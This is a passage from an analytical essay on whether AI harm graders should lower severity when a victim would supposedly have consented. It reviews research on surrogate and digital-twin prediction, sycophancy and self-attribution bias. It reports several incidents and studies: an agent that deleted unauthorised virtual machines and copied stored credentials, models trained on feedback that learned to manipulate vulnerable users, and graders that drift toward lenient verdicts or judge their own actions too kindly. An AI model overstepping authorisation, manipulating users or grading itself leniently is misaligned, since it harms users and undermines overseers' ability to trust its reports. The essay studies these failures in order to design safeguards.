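Under the constitution, Claude should not tell even white lies, which limits this exception. The assistant could keep quiet about the party, but it should not tell Mara that nobody has planned anything. A grader could limit its use of hypothetical consent in the same way, with a separate rule that applies even when it predicts that the victim would have accepted the harm.

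The constitution's discussion of harm refers to actual consent. Under it, Claude should weigh whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it, along with other factors such as how likely and how severe the harm is. Consent can therefore make a risk more acceptable, but it does not decide the matter alone. Mara had not consented to anything, so consent would not have counted in favour of sending out her address.

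OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, relies more on a chain of command that ranks the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. It tells models to interpret unclear instructions according to what the people giving them are trying to achieve. This also involves guessing what someone would want, but that someone is the person giving the instructions. Under this principle alone, the assistant would have considered what Mara's friend wanted. Mara's protection would have to come from the document's separate privacy rules, which don't depend on guessing what she would have said.

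## How well an AI system can know what someone would have accepted

The four versions of Mara are easy to tell apart because each comes with a description. A real grader has only the friend's note, perhaps some records about Mara, and whatever it can infer from other people's answers. If it lowers a grade because of what it thinks she would have said, it matters how often such guesses are wrong, a problem doctors have had to worry about for decades.

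### How well relatives do

When a patient can't make decisions, doctors in many countries ask a relative, or someone she named in advance, to choose as she would have chosen. This practice is known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer.

Researchers test how well people can predict what someone would accept by studying patients who can still speak for themselves. They describe an imagined illness, ask the patient which treatments she would want, and ask her surrogate (the person who would decide for her) to guess her answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time.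 Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the review's margin of error as 63% to 72%, and adds that surrogates were right 79% of the time about the patient's current health but only 58% of the time on scenarios involving dementia. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), found a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

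Knowing the patient well seems to help less than one would expect. In the 2006 review, surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and neither did surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, such discussions may mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Some studies in the dementia review are more encouraging. In one, surrogates guessed better after listening to the patient talk through her values with a researcher, so the content of the conversation may matter.

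Some surrogates also seem to judge what would be good for the patient instead of predicting what she would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mostly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than about her preferences. Mara's friend may have done the same when he wrote that she would have been happy.

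### Patient preference predictors

If relatives are this unreliable, a statistical rule might do as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried a very crude one. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise that she doesn't. It uses no information about the patient's character or beliefs, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. (Both figures exceed 68% because, the researchers suspect, the scenarios they could use were easier than average.)

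Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed this idea in 2014 as the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. A large survey would ask people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and which treatments they would want in various imagined situations. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with the people surveyed and estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment.

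Such a predictor would do badly for anyone whose wishes are unusual for her group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a version built on a language model. Developers would train the model further on material from the patient herself, such as emails, blog posts, health records, earlier treatment decisions, or answers to questionnaires she completed while well. The model would estimate which treatments she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain these preferences are.

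For a grader, the most interesting estimate is how Mara would want others to decide, because it could distinguish willing Mara from slighted Mara, who resents that nobody asked. Earp and colleagues say it is an open question how accurately a model could infer such preferences.

The personalised version has a problem outside medicine. To find out whether Mara would mind twenty people having her address, a grader might have to read her emails, and it would be strange to excuse a small intrusion by committing a much larger one. Earp and colleagues want the patient's permission to use such material where possible, but they don't take a position on what to do without permission.

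### A prediction is not a decision

A patient has not refused a feeding tube just because a system predicts, correctly and with certainty, that she would. Earp and colleagues discuss critics who think that respecting her means relying on the reasons and values she would have used herself, which a prediction based on her age and religion leaves out. The personalised predictor partly meets this objection because it learns from her own words. Some critics go further and argue that software cannot appreciate anyone's reasons.

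Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a husband remembers his wife saying last month that she would never want a feeding tube, doctors can rely on his report even if he never understood her reasons. They also cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still give priority to family involvement once they learn that relatives often don't know their wishes. This suggests that many patients care a good deal about getting an accurate account of their wishes, whoever provides it.

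The reply is good when the patient is unconscious and somebody has to guess, but it is much weaker when an assistant could have asked. Earp and colleagues also suggest that people should be able to choose in advance whether to have a predictor. If Mara had told her friends to let an assistant settle such matters for her, she would have actually consented to the method, and an occasional wrong guess would be much easier to defend.

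### Tests on treatment choices

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) reports the first working test of a machine-learning predictor, which used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland. The researchers built three models to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic facts, one used the kind of data found in health records, and one used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

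This accuracy is about as good as the typical human surrogate's, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, a program that always answered yes would be right 65% of the time. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, welcome the result as an early version of their idea and note that two of the people who produced it were critics who had doubted that a language model could predict patients' preferences. Starke and colleagues used other machine-learning methods, so their result doesn't settle whether a language model could.

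Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 50 simulated patients, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of a patient's choices between treatments, GPT-4 predicted 20 further choices with 70.5% accuracy. Given only five, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than a coin flip.

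*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) simulated 605 people choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4 predicted a person's choice correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one of their earlier choices and 80.0% after seeing five. One choice reveals very little about a person, so most of this accuracy probably came from knowing what patients generally prefer. Simulated patients may also be more consistent than real ones, because a statistical model produces their choices.

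### Digital twins

Outside medicine, researchers have built "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular living person would. In the largest test so far, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies. They gave each person's earlier answers to a language model and had the resulting twin take part in the same studies, which together measured 164 outcomes.

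They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
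|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were 75% accurate, but a model that knew nothing about the person scored 73%. The hundreds of extra answers helped the twins to rank people, but only modestly. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but this did not help much either, and the highest correlation they got from any set-up was 0.232.

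The twins were least accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and were also less accurate for people whose political views or religious attendance were not moderate. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did, because the model shifted everyone's answers towards its own typical answer. This is a serious weakness in a grader because, where most people would agree to something, the model's typical answer is presumably yes, and the people it misjudges will include those who would have refused.

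Some of the errors are also systematic. Twins rated online targeting as less intrusive of privacy than the people they represented did, and they were less accurate on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. Letting a friend's guests have your address is presumably the socially acceptable answer. Peng and colleagues studied online advertising, not party invitations, but a grader that relied on such a twin of Mara would probably overestimate her willingness to share her address.

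Other studies report better figures. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), an AI interviewer spoke to more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict their survey answers. The participants answered the surveys twice, two weeks apart, so that the researchers could compare the model's accuracy with the participants' own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the current results for a general social survey as 0.83 with the interview and 0.74 with demographic facts alone. The interview therefore seems to improve predictions considerably, at least for this survey. The score for economic games was only 0.66.

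These scores are easy to misread. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that an earlier, widely quoted figure of 85% from the same project means the model predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people repeated them, not that it was right 85% of the time. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the twins that Peng and colleagues later tested, the raw accuracy was about 72%, or 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

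Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions the models had not seen. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.590, about three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the German test questions came from the same survey as the answers used to build the twins, whereas Peng and colleagues ran new studies. A grader's question about Mara is more like a new study, unless she has often answered questions about who may have her address.

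Three more papers from 2026 suggest that predicting a group is much easier than predicting one of its members. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models the earlier answers of people in a Dutch survey panel and tested how well the models predicted their later answers. The models came closer to the overall spread of answers but remained limited at predicting individuals. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, found the same pattern when they interviewed people, built agents from the interviews, and compared the agents' opinions of new product ideas with the people's own. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality and warns that a low average error can mean a model is just guessing near the population average.

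### What an 80% predictor does to a discount

Suppose a grader has a predictor that is right 80% of the time about people who would have accepted an act and 80% of the time about people who would have refused. That is generous by the standards of these studies. How much its answer is worth still depends on how many people would have accepted in the first place. If *a* is the predictor's accuracy and *p* is the share of people who would accept, then the share of its "would accept" verdicts that are wrong is

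(1 − a)(1 − p) / [(1 − a)(1 − p) + a × p]

The table shows this calculation for 100 people. Its last three rows use the invented numbers from earlier, where sending out someone's address without asking counts as a wrong of 1 if she would have accepted it and 3 if she would have refused.

| | 70 of 100 would accept | 30 of 100 would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepters the predictor marks as accepting | 56 | 24 |
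| Refusers the predictor marks as accepting | 6 | 14 |
| Share of those marks that are wrong | 6 of 62, about 10% | 14 of 38, about 37% |
| Starting grade, before any prediction | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Correct grade after a "would accept" mark | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Grade if the grader treats the mark as a fact | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The predictor is equally good in both columns, but when only 30% of people would accept, more than a third of those it marks as accepting would have said no. A grader that believed every mark would lower the grades in those cases by 1.4, about twice the 0.7 that the evidence supports. When 70% would accept, it would lower them by 0.6 instead of 0.4. In both columns, whenever the predictor wrongly marked a refuser as accepting, the grader would give a 1 to a wrong that deserved a 3.

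The grader can avoid the systematic error by using a probability instead of a yes or no. If the chance that Mara would have refused is *r*, the grade on this scale is 1 + 2r, and no discount is larger than the evidence allows. This requires a predictor with accurate probabilities, so that of all the people it gives an 80% chance of accepting, about 80% would accept. Earp and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that language models can sound equally confident whether or not they have good grounds. In Cheng and colleagues' kidney study, GPT-4's average stated confidence was close to its actual accuracy, but a model can be accurate about its confidence on average and still be overconfident about the people who would refuse.

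Real predictors are also unlikely to be equally good at recognising people who would accept and people who would refuse. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to guess the answer. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but guessing yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time, because 195 of the patients wanted the drug. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

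A surrogate's yes in that study was therefore almost worthless as evidence about the particular patient. The chance that a patient would refuse was 2.5% overall and about 2.1% when the surrogate said yes. The surrogates did far worse at predicting whether patients would join a certain kind of clinical trial. Of the 100 patients they expected to say yes, 43 said no.

Mara's friend is in the same position as the surrogates. His note can justify judging the harm much less serious only if many people would object to party guests having their address, which is also when his mistakes matter most.

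The grader also has to choose the right group for the starting figure. Most people might let a friend give their address to twenty guests, but probably far fewer would if someone had once turned up uninvited at their old flat. A grader that doesn't know about Mara's former colleague will compare her with the wrong people, and a more accurate survey of those people won't fix that. Errors like these can be honest mistakes, but someone who wants a lower grade can also cause them deliberately by choosing what the predictor sees.

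### Whether there is always an answer to predict

There may sometimes be no definite answer to what Mara would have said, because "if someone had asked her" doesn't specify who asks, when, or in what words. She might say yes if her friend rang at lunchtime to ask whether a few people could send her a card, and no if an unfamiliar AI assistant emailed her at midnight for permission to give twenty people her home address.

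One way to narrow this down is to imagine the smallest change to what happened, in which the assistant messages Mara just before it would have sent the invitations. But the assistant could have worded that message in many ways, and her answer would have depended on the wording. If she would have agreed to half of the reasonable versions and refused the rest, it is no more accurate to say that she would have agreed than that she would have refused.

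People's answers are unstable enough to make this a practical problem. In the survey behind *Twin-2K-500*, the figures imply that people who answered the same questions twice scored only about 82% on the accuracy measure used for the digital twins. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of end-of-life wishes in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A change of mind doesn't prove that the earlier answer was arbitrary, since people learn things and their health changes. But a prediction needs to specify the date it applies to, because the correct answer may change within months.

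Researchers cannot reliably check a prediction of a patient's wishes by asking her once she recovers. Earp and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that her answer may differ from the one she would have given before, particularly if the illness has changed her deeply. They recommend comparing predictors on people who can still answer, but accept that no method can establish for certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted.

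Some people have no view until somebody asks. Mara may never have thought about who should have her address. If so, she would have made up her mind while reading the question, and being asked would have partly shaped her answer. An AI system that predicted her answer correctly would still be wrong to report it as something she already wanted.

These doubts shouldn't be exaggerated. Most of the patients in that review kept the same preferences over time. Someone who has always lent her ladder to anyone on the street would have lent it to her neighbour however he asked, and the unwilling Mara would have refused whether a stranger, a friend or a computer asked her. We rely on rough dispositions like these whenever we buy someone a present or order for a friend who is late to the restaurant. To know what someone would have accepted, we only need her answer to be the same across the versions of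 the question that could realistically have come up.

A grader could test for this by describing the request to a model of Mara in twenty different ways and checking whether the answer changes. But language models are sensitive to politeness and word choice, so varying answers might reflect the model rather than Mara. Twenty identical answers might only mean that the model had predicted what most people would say. The test would be more convincing if the predictor had already distinguished real people with firm views from those who were undecided.

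If the evidence suggests that Mara's answer would have depended on how someone asked, the grader has no good reason to lower or raise the grade from its starting point. Unlike unwilling Mara, she would not have been firmly against sharing her address, but she had not decided to share it either, and asking would have given her the chance to decide.

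## How the reasoning can be manipulated in automated systems

An honest predictor will sometimes be wrong about whether Mara would have accepted the harm, and its mistakes can raise or lower the severity grade. Someone who wants a low grade only needs a mistake that lowers it, and the discount makes such mistakes easy to produce. Mara isn't there to contradict a claim that she would have accepted the harm, and there is no record to check it against because nobody asked her. The person making the claim also often looks better if the grader believes it.

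The claim that Mara would have agreed is harder to test than other excuses. If the friend says that no guest misused the address, one complaint can prove him wrong. But if Mara denies that she would have agreed, he can still reply that she would have felt differently if someone had asked her nicely beforehand.

A grader can also misapply the discount even when no one lies, if it has only one side's account or if its training rewarded leniency.

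### Claims from someone who benefits

How much the friend's note is worth depends on how much likelier he was to write it if it was true. Suppose that 30% of people would let a friend's guests have their address. Suppose also that friends write such notes in 95% of the cases where the person would have agreed, and in 80% of the cases where she would have refused, because they want to defend themselves or have honestly misjudged her. Given the note, the chance that Mara would have agreed is

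0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

The note raises the estimated probability that she would have accepted from 30% to 34%. On the earlier scale, where the wrong is 1 if she would have accepted and 3 if she would have refused, the grade should fall from 2.4 to about 2.3. A grader that treated the friend's claim as certain would give a grade of 1.

Language models may too easily believe a user who says the victim would have accepted the harm, because they tend to side with whoever is talking to them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. (This is a different group from the Cheng and colleagues who studied treatment choices.) On average, the models endorsed what users had done or proposed 49% more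 often than humans did.

Some of the test cases came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent and forging a supervisor's signature.

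A forum can be wrong, so a model that disagrees with it isn't necessarily biased. A better test gives a model the same quarrel twice, told once by each side. *ELEPHANT* (2025) includes such a test in its framework for measuring *social sycophancy*, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) report in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. Favouring both opponents requires inconsistent moral judgments, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out.

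Other measures of sycophancy are less reliable because they partly measure good manners. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that human replies scored as more sycophantic after researchers rewrote them to sound more open to the other person's view without changing their conclusions. *FIGS* (2026) similarly criticizes ELEPHANT's scores for single replies for counting warmth as sycophancy, and considers the test with two tellings more direct.

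All of these models were advising users, not grading incidents, so their responses are only indirect evidence about the friend's note. Some evidence also points the other way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added short remarks to 2,939 posts from the same forum to see whether four models would change their verdicts. When the writer insisted that he had done nothing wrong, the models became 1.9 percentage points more likely to blame him alone. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Adding a sentence of self-defence led three of the four models to switch from blaming nobody to blaming him.

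The friend's note defends him and also makes a claim about Mara. None of these experiments tested a claim that an absent person would have agreed.

One remedy is to have the grader record a grade before it sees the note, then grade again with the note and store both grades. Somebody can then see any reduction and ask what evidence supports it. The evidence should date from before the act and come from someone other than the friend. A developer could also rewrite the incident as Mara would tell it and check that the grade stays the same.

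Reading the grader's written reasoning is less dependable than comparing its grades with and without the note. OpenAI tested whether a monitor could tell from a model's reasoning that a user's suggested answer to a moral question had influenced the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to reason directly about the question without mentioning the suggestion, which made the influence harder to detect. Comparing grades avoids this problem but requires running the grader twice.

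### Choosing what to imagine

A grader can also give a harm a low grade by imagining that the victim was asked under conditions that made her likely to accept. Suppose the assistant opens Mara's medical file and sends it to her friend so that he can plan the party food around her allergies. The grader rates the harm at 8 before considering whether she would have accepted it. It then multiplies the 8 by (1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that she would have. Here are five ways to imagine asking her, with invented estimates of p.

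| Imagined condition | p | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends her a message that morning | 0.20 | 6.4 |
| The assistant tells her exactly what her friend will read | 0.35 | 5.2 |
| A survey asks people like her | 0.40 | 4.8 |
| Her friend asks her in person and explains why | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Someone asks her after a successful party | 0.70 | 2.4 |

Someone could defend each of these. The average p is 0.43, which gives a grade of about 4.6, but a grader who picks the most convenient condition can get 2.4, roughly half that, without getting any facts wrong.

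Enoch's test for idealisation would exclude some of these conditions but would rarely leave only one. The question asked after the party is the easiest to exclude, because it measures how glad she is rather than whether she would have agreed. The other four average 5.1, and the most convenient of them still gives 4.0.

Searching for more conditions makes things worse. Suppose that the estimates from defensible conditions are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.7. If a grader tries n of them independently and keeps the highest, its expected p is

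0.2 + 0.5 × n / (n + 1)

With one condition, the expected p is 0.45 and the grade is 4.4. The grade falls to about 3.1 with five conditions and about 2.6 with twenty, even though the grader has no new information about Mara. A model that writes long reasoning before it answers can consider many conditions, and the person reading the result may notice only the one it chose.

Training can produce the same result without any deliberate search. Suppose a grader starts by using each of the five conditions equally often, and its developer rewards low grades by scoring each answer as 10 minus the grade. The rewards are then 3.6, 4.8, 5.2, 6.0 and 7.6. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies how often the grader uses a condition by its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to one. The condition that gives the lowest grade rises from 20% of cases to about 63% after five rounds and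 89% after ten. Over the ten rounds, the average grade falls from about 4.6 to 2.6. Training does not correct this drift, because the reward never depends on what Mara would have said.

A developer is unlikely to reward low grades on purpose, but it might do so by accident if it uses ratings from the people whose conduct the system judges. Those people probably prefer low grades. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. *ELEPHANT* also reports that human preference datasets, which developers use to train models, implicitly reward sycophancy. Neither study trained a grader on its own grades, so the drift towards convenient conditions is still a prediction.

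There is better evidence that models' moral verdicts depend on how someone presents a case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small edits, such as altering an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were given the same text again. But retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%, even though the underlying conflict was the same.

The way the models were asked for a verdict mattered just as much. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts, and moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. When the models received only the post and could respond freely, the verdict inferred from the reply differed in 55% of cases. Across these changes to the procedure, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the writer to clearing him, and 395 went the other way.

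Much of that imbalance probably comes from the free responses, where models tended to offer support and practical advice instead of blame. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models that reason at length before answering were not much better, since changes to the procedure still altered 19.4% of their verdicts. The experiments support the worry about convenient conditions only indirectly, because they varied how people described an event, not which imagined event the model considered.

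Models may also infer consent too readily when the imagined question contains a falsehood. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeats an experiment by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, who found that people see more consent when a lie concerns terms that matter to the victim than when it concerns the basic nature of what she is agreeing to, even though they say the first kind of lie would matter more to her. Seven of eight models showed the same pattern. The victims in that study had actually agreed to something, but a similar tendency could lead a grader to accept an imagined yes from Mara even if the imagined question misstated a detail she cares about, such as who would see her file.

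The most direct remedy is to set the imagined question before anyone knows what grade it will produce. In a standard version, the person acting might ask Mara just beforehand, in neutral words, and accurately describe what would happen and who would be affected. The Court of Appeal imposed a similar limit when it refused to let a protester decide what the imagined owners knew about the climate. A standard question will suit some cases badly, so the grader should also report the range of answers from other reasonable versions. If the range is as wide as 0.2 to 0.7, the grader has little basis for a discount.

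The formula also needs to change. Multiplying the whole grade by (1 − p) discounts the harm and the blame as well as the wrong, and when p is 1 the grade falls to zero, even though nobody asked the victim.

### Leaving people out

Suppose Mara shares her flat with Ines, who moved there to escape a violent ex-partner. When the assistant sends out Mara's address, it also sends out Ines's. The friend's note may be completely true of Mara, but it gives the grader no information about Ines.

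Leaving out affected people makes agreement look more likely. If the grader considers only one person, who has an 80% chance of accepting the act, the formula lowers a grade of 8 to 1.6. If the act affects five such people and their answers are independent, the chance that all of them would accept is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the grade is about 5.4. The answers of people who know each other are probably not independent, which would raise the chance that they all accept, but that chance can't be higher than the chance that the least willing of them would accept.

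In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that sycophantic replies, which side with the user, were less likely than other replies to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. The study covered only people already in the user's story, so it did not test whether a model would notice someone like Ines, whom the user had never mentioned.

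OpenAI tests for what "a reasonable user" would object to. This test would miss both Ines and Mara, so a developer who copied it for a personal assistant would need to change the wording.

The grader should therefore list the people affected before it estimates what any of them would have accepted. The prompts that Levine and colleagues wrote for virtual bargaining include a similar step. But a list based only on the friend's account will omit anyone he didn't mention. It would be better to start from a record of what the assistant did and ask whose home, money, accounts or private information each step involved. The grader can then give each person a separate grade, so that Mara's willingness lowers only her own. If it can't identify someone, it should leave that person's grade at the starting figure.

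This takes more work, and sometimes a grader will have to look up private information to find out who was affected. For most small incidents, asking who else lives at an address or appears in a file would be enough.

### A grader judging its own side

The assistant may have written in its reasoning that Mara would be happy for the guests to have her address. If the same model then grades the incident, it may treat this sentence as evidence of what Mara would have accepted, although the assistant only wrote it to excuse what it was about to do. The grade can then be too lenient even if nobody else argues for leniency.

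*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears as something they have just done. The study tested ten models on writing code and using tools such as email. In the baseline, the model rated the risk or correctness of an action shown in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it rated the action in the same reply that contained it or in a later turn of the same conversation.

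In one simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Shifts this large were not typical, but reversals towards leniency were five to ten times as common as reversals towards severity. In a coding test, models became five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

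The bias also made models worse at telling good work from bad, because it mostly raised the ratings of faulty code. In new conversations, models rated working code above faulty code 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when a model rated its own code in a later turn, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Seeing the code in its own side of the conversation did matter, especially when the model had really written it. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action commits the model to it and so affects its later judgments. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help. The researchers describe their datasets as simple, and they did not study long tasks in realistic settings or claims about what anyone would have accepted.

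The proposed remedy, which takes little effort, is to copy the record of the action into a new conversation and ask for the grade there. A developer should probably remove the assistant's guesses about consent from this copy, or at least label them as claims by the system under review. The assistant's reasoning still matters for judging culpability, so another grader could read it separately.

A model may still favour its own output when it judges it in a new conversation. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), judge models favour their own outputs even when they aren't told who wrote what. Some of this preference is legitimate, since a model's own answer may be better. The paper separates justified from unjustified preferences by comparing them with the verdicts of models from other families. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also uses outside judges to measure the bias, but notes that the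 tasks agents perform need further study.

Not every test finds the bias. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) found no sign that a GPT-4o judge favoured its own reasoning over that of two other models. The check used only 54 samples from each model, and the researchers still recommend using a separate judge.

METR's catalogue of agent incidents shows how the problem can arise in practice. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the 44 incidents, seven of which came from the safety report on that model. There is no evidence that it favoured itself, and METR's method limits the effect of any bias because the model only chooses a position within a tier that has already been set. A comparison with scores from another company's model would still be useful.

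Using a different model as the grader removes only part of the conflict of interest if the same company chooses it, writes its instructions and decides which scores to publish. An outside reviewer would need to see a random sample of incidents, including those the grader rated harmless.

### Agents that assume permission

An agent can use the same reasoning before it acts, by deciding that the owner would approve and going ahead. None of the coding incidents in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 is a clear case of this, though other developers' reports from 2026 may contain one. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mainly to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its assumption that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it.

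In the closest case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). When it couldn't find them where it looked, it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected. In another case, a user asked the model to keep a job running, and it searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine.

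OpenAI does not report that the model in either case thought about what the user would have said. "She would have agreed" is a claim about the owner's wishes, unlike "nobody told me not to." But a lenient grader could add that claim afterwards, reasoning that someone who wanted three machines deleted would hardly mind losing three others. The user did object, which shows how wrong that reasoning could be.

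Accidents are a separate case. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files when it tried to change the location of a temporary directory and wiped their home directory instead. OpenAI called this an "honest mistake". OpenAI says the newer GPT-6 Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, but even if such incidents are now rarer, a grader still has to decide how to treat them.

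### Shaping preferences and then citing them

An assistant can also increase the discount by influencing what its users accept, even if the grader predicts everyone's wishes perfectly. Suppose an assistant shares its users' addresses by default for a year and tells anyone who objects that most people don't mind. At the start, 30% of users would have accepted this, and by the end 70% would. On the scale from 1 to 3, the starting grade for sharing someone's address improves from 2.4 to 1.6, although the assistant is still doing the same thing.

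Howard's clown, whose father broke his legs, is an extreme example of someone who came to approve of his treatment partly because of the treatment itself. An AI system could have this effect to a smaller degree on far more people, even unintentionally. If users stop complaining about something once they are used to it, training that rewards fewer complaints will favour whatever gets them used to it.

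Williams and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this kind of risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and some of the models learned to manipulate users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. The study shows that such training can go wrong, but it used simulated users and models that are now old, so it doesn't show how often deployed systems manipulate users.

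In two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply, and in a third they discussed a conflict of their own with a model. Those who received sycophantic replies rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right than those who received critical ones, and were 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not reduce the effect, and many described the sycophantic models as objective or fair.

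This evidence is indirect. The models changed how people judged their own conduct, not what they would accept from others, and the researchers measured the effect right after a single reply or conversation. But if people mistake flattery for neutral advice, they may not be able to tell a grader how much a system has influenced what they want.

A grader could use preferences that people recorded before they used the system, or compare the system's users with similar people who haven't used it. If 70% of users would accept an act but only 30% of comparable non-users would, the grader should start from 30% until someone explains the difference. The explanation might be innocent, since people who don't mind sharing their address may be more likely to choose an assistant that shares it, and other users may have learned from experience that the risk is small.

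This remedy has a drawback, because people are entitled to change their minds. It would be insulting to tell Mara that only her views from before she used the assistant count. If she now actually consents to sharing her address, the assistant should normally be able to rely on that. The restriction applies only to judging a harm less serious because she would have agreed to it. A company's harm shouldn't be graded as less serious on a guess that Mara would have agreed, when its own product may have led her to agree.

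### Four rules for a grader

Remedies for particular abuses all take effort, and a developer may prefer a simple rule that leaves less to abuse. Here are four candidates:

- **No discount.** The grader ignores what the affected party would have said.
- **A separate record.** The grader writes down whether she would have accepted the act, and on what evidence, but leaves the grade unchanged.
- **Increases only.** Evidence that she would have refused may raise the grade, but evidence that she would have accepted may not lower it.
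- **A capped discount.** The grader may lower the grade by a fixed amount at most, and only if nobody could have asked her and there is strong evidence that she would have accepted.

We can compare them using the earlier violation score, which measures only the wrong and starts at 2. The cap is 1 point. In a fifth case, nobody can ask Mara because she is under anaesthetic when a pipe bursts in her flat. The assistant gives a plumber the code to her door. When the same thing happened last year, she gave a plumber the code herself.

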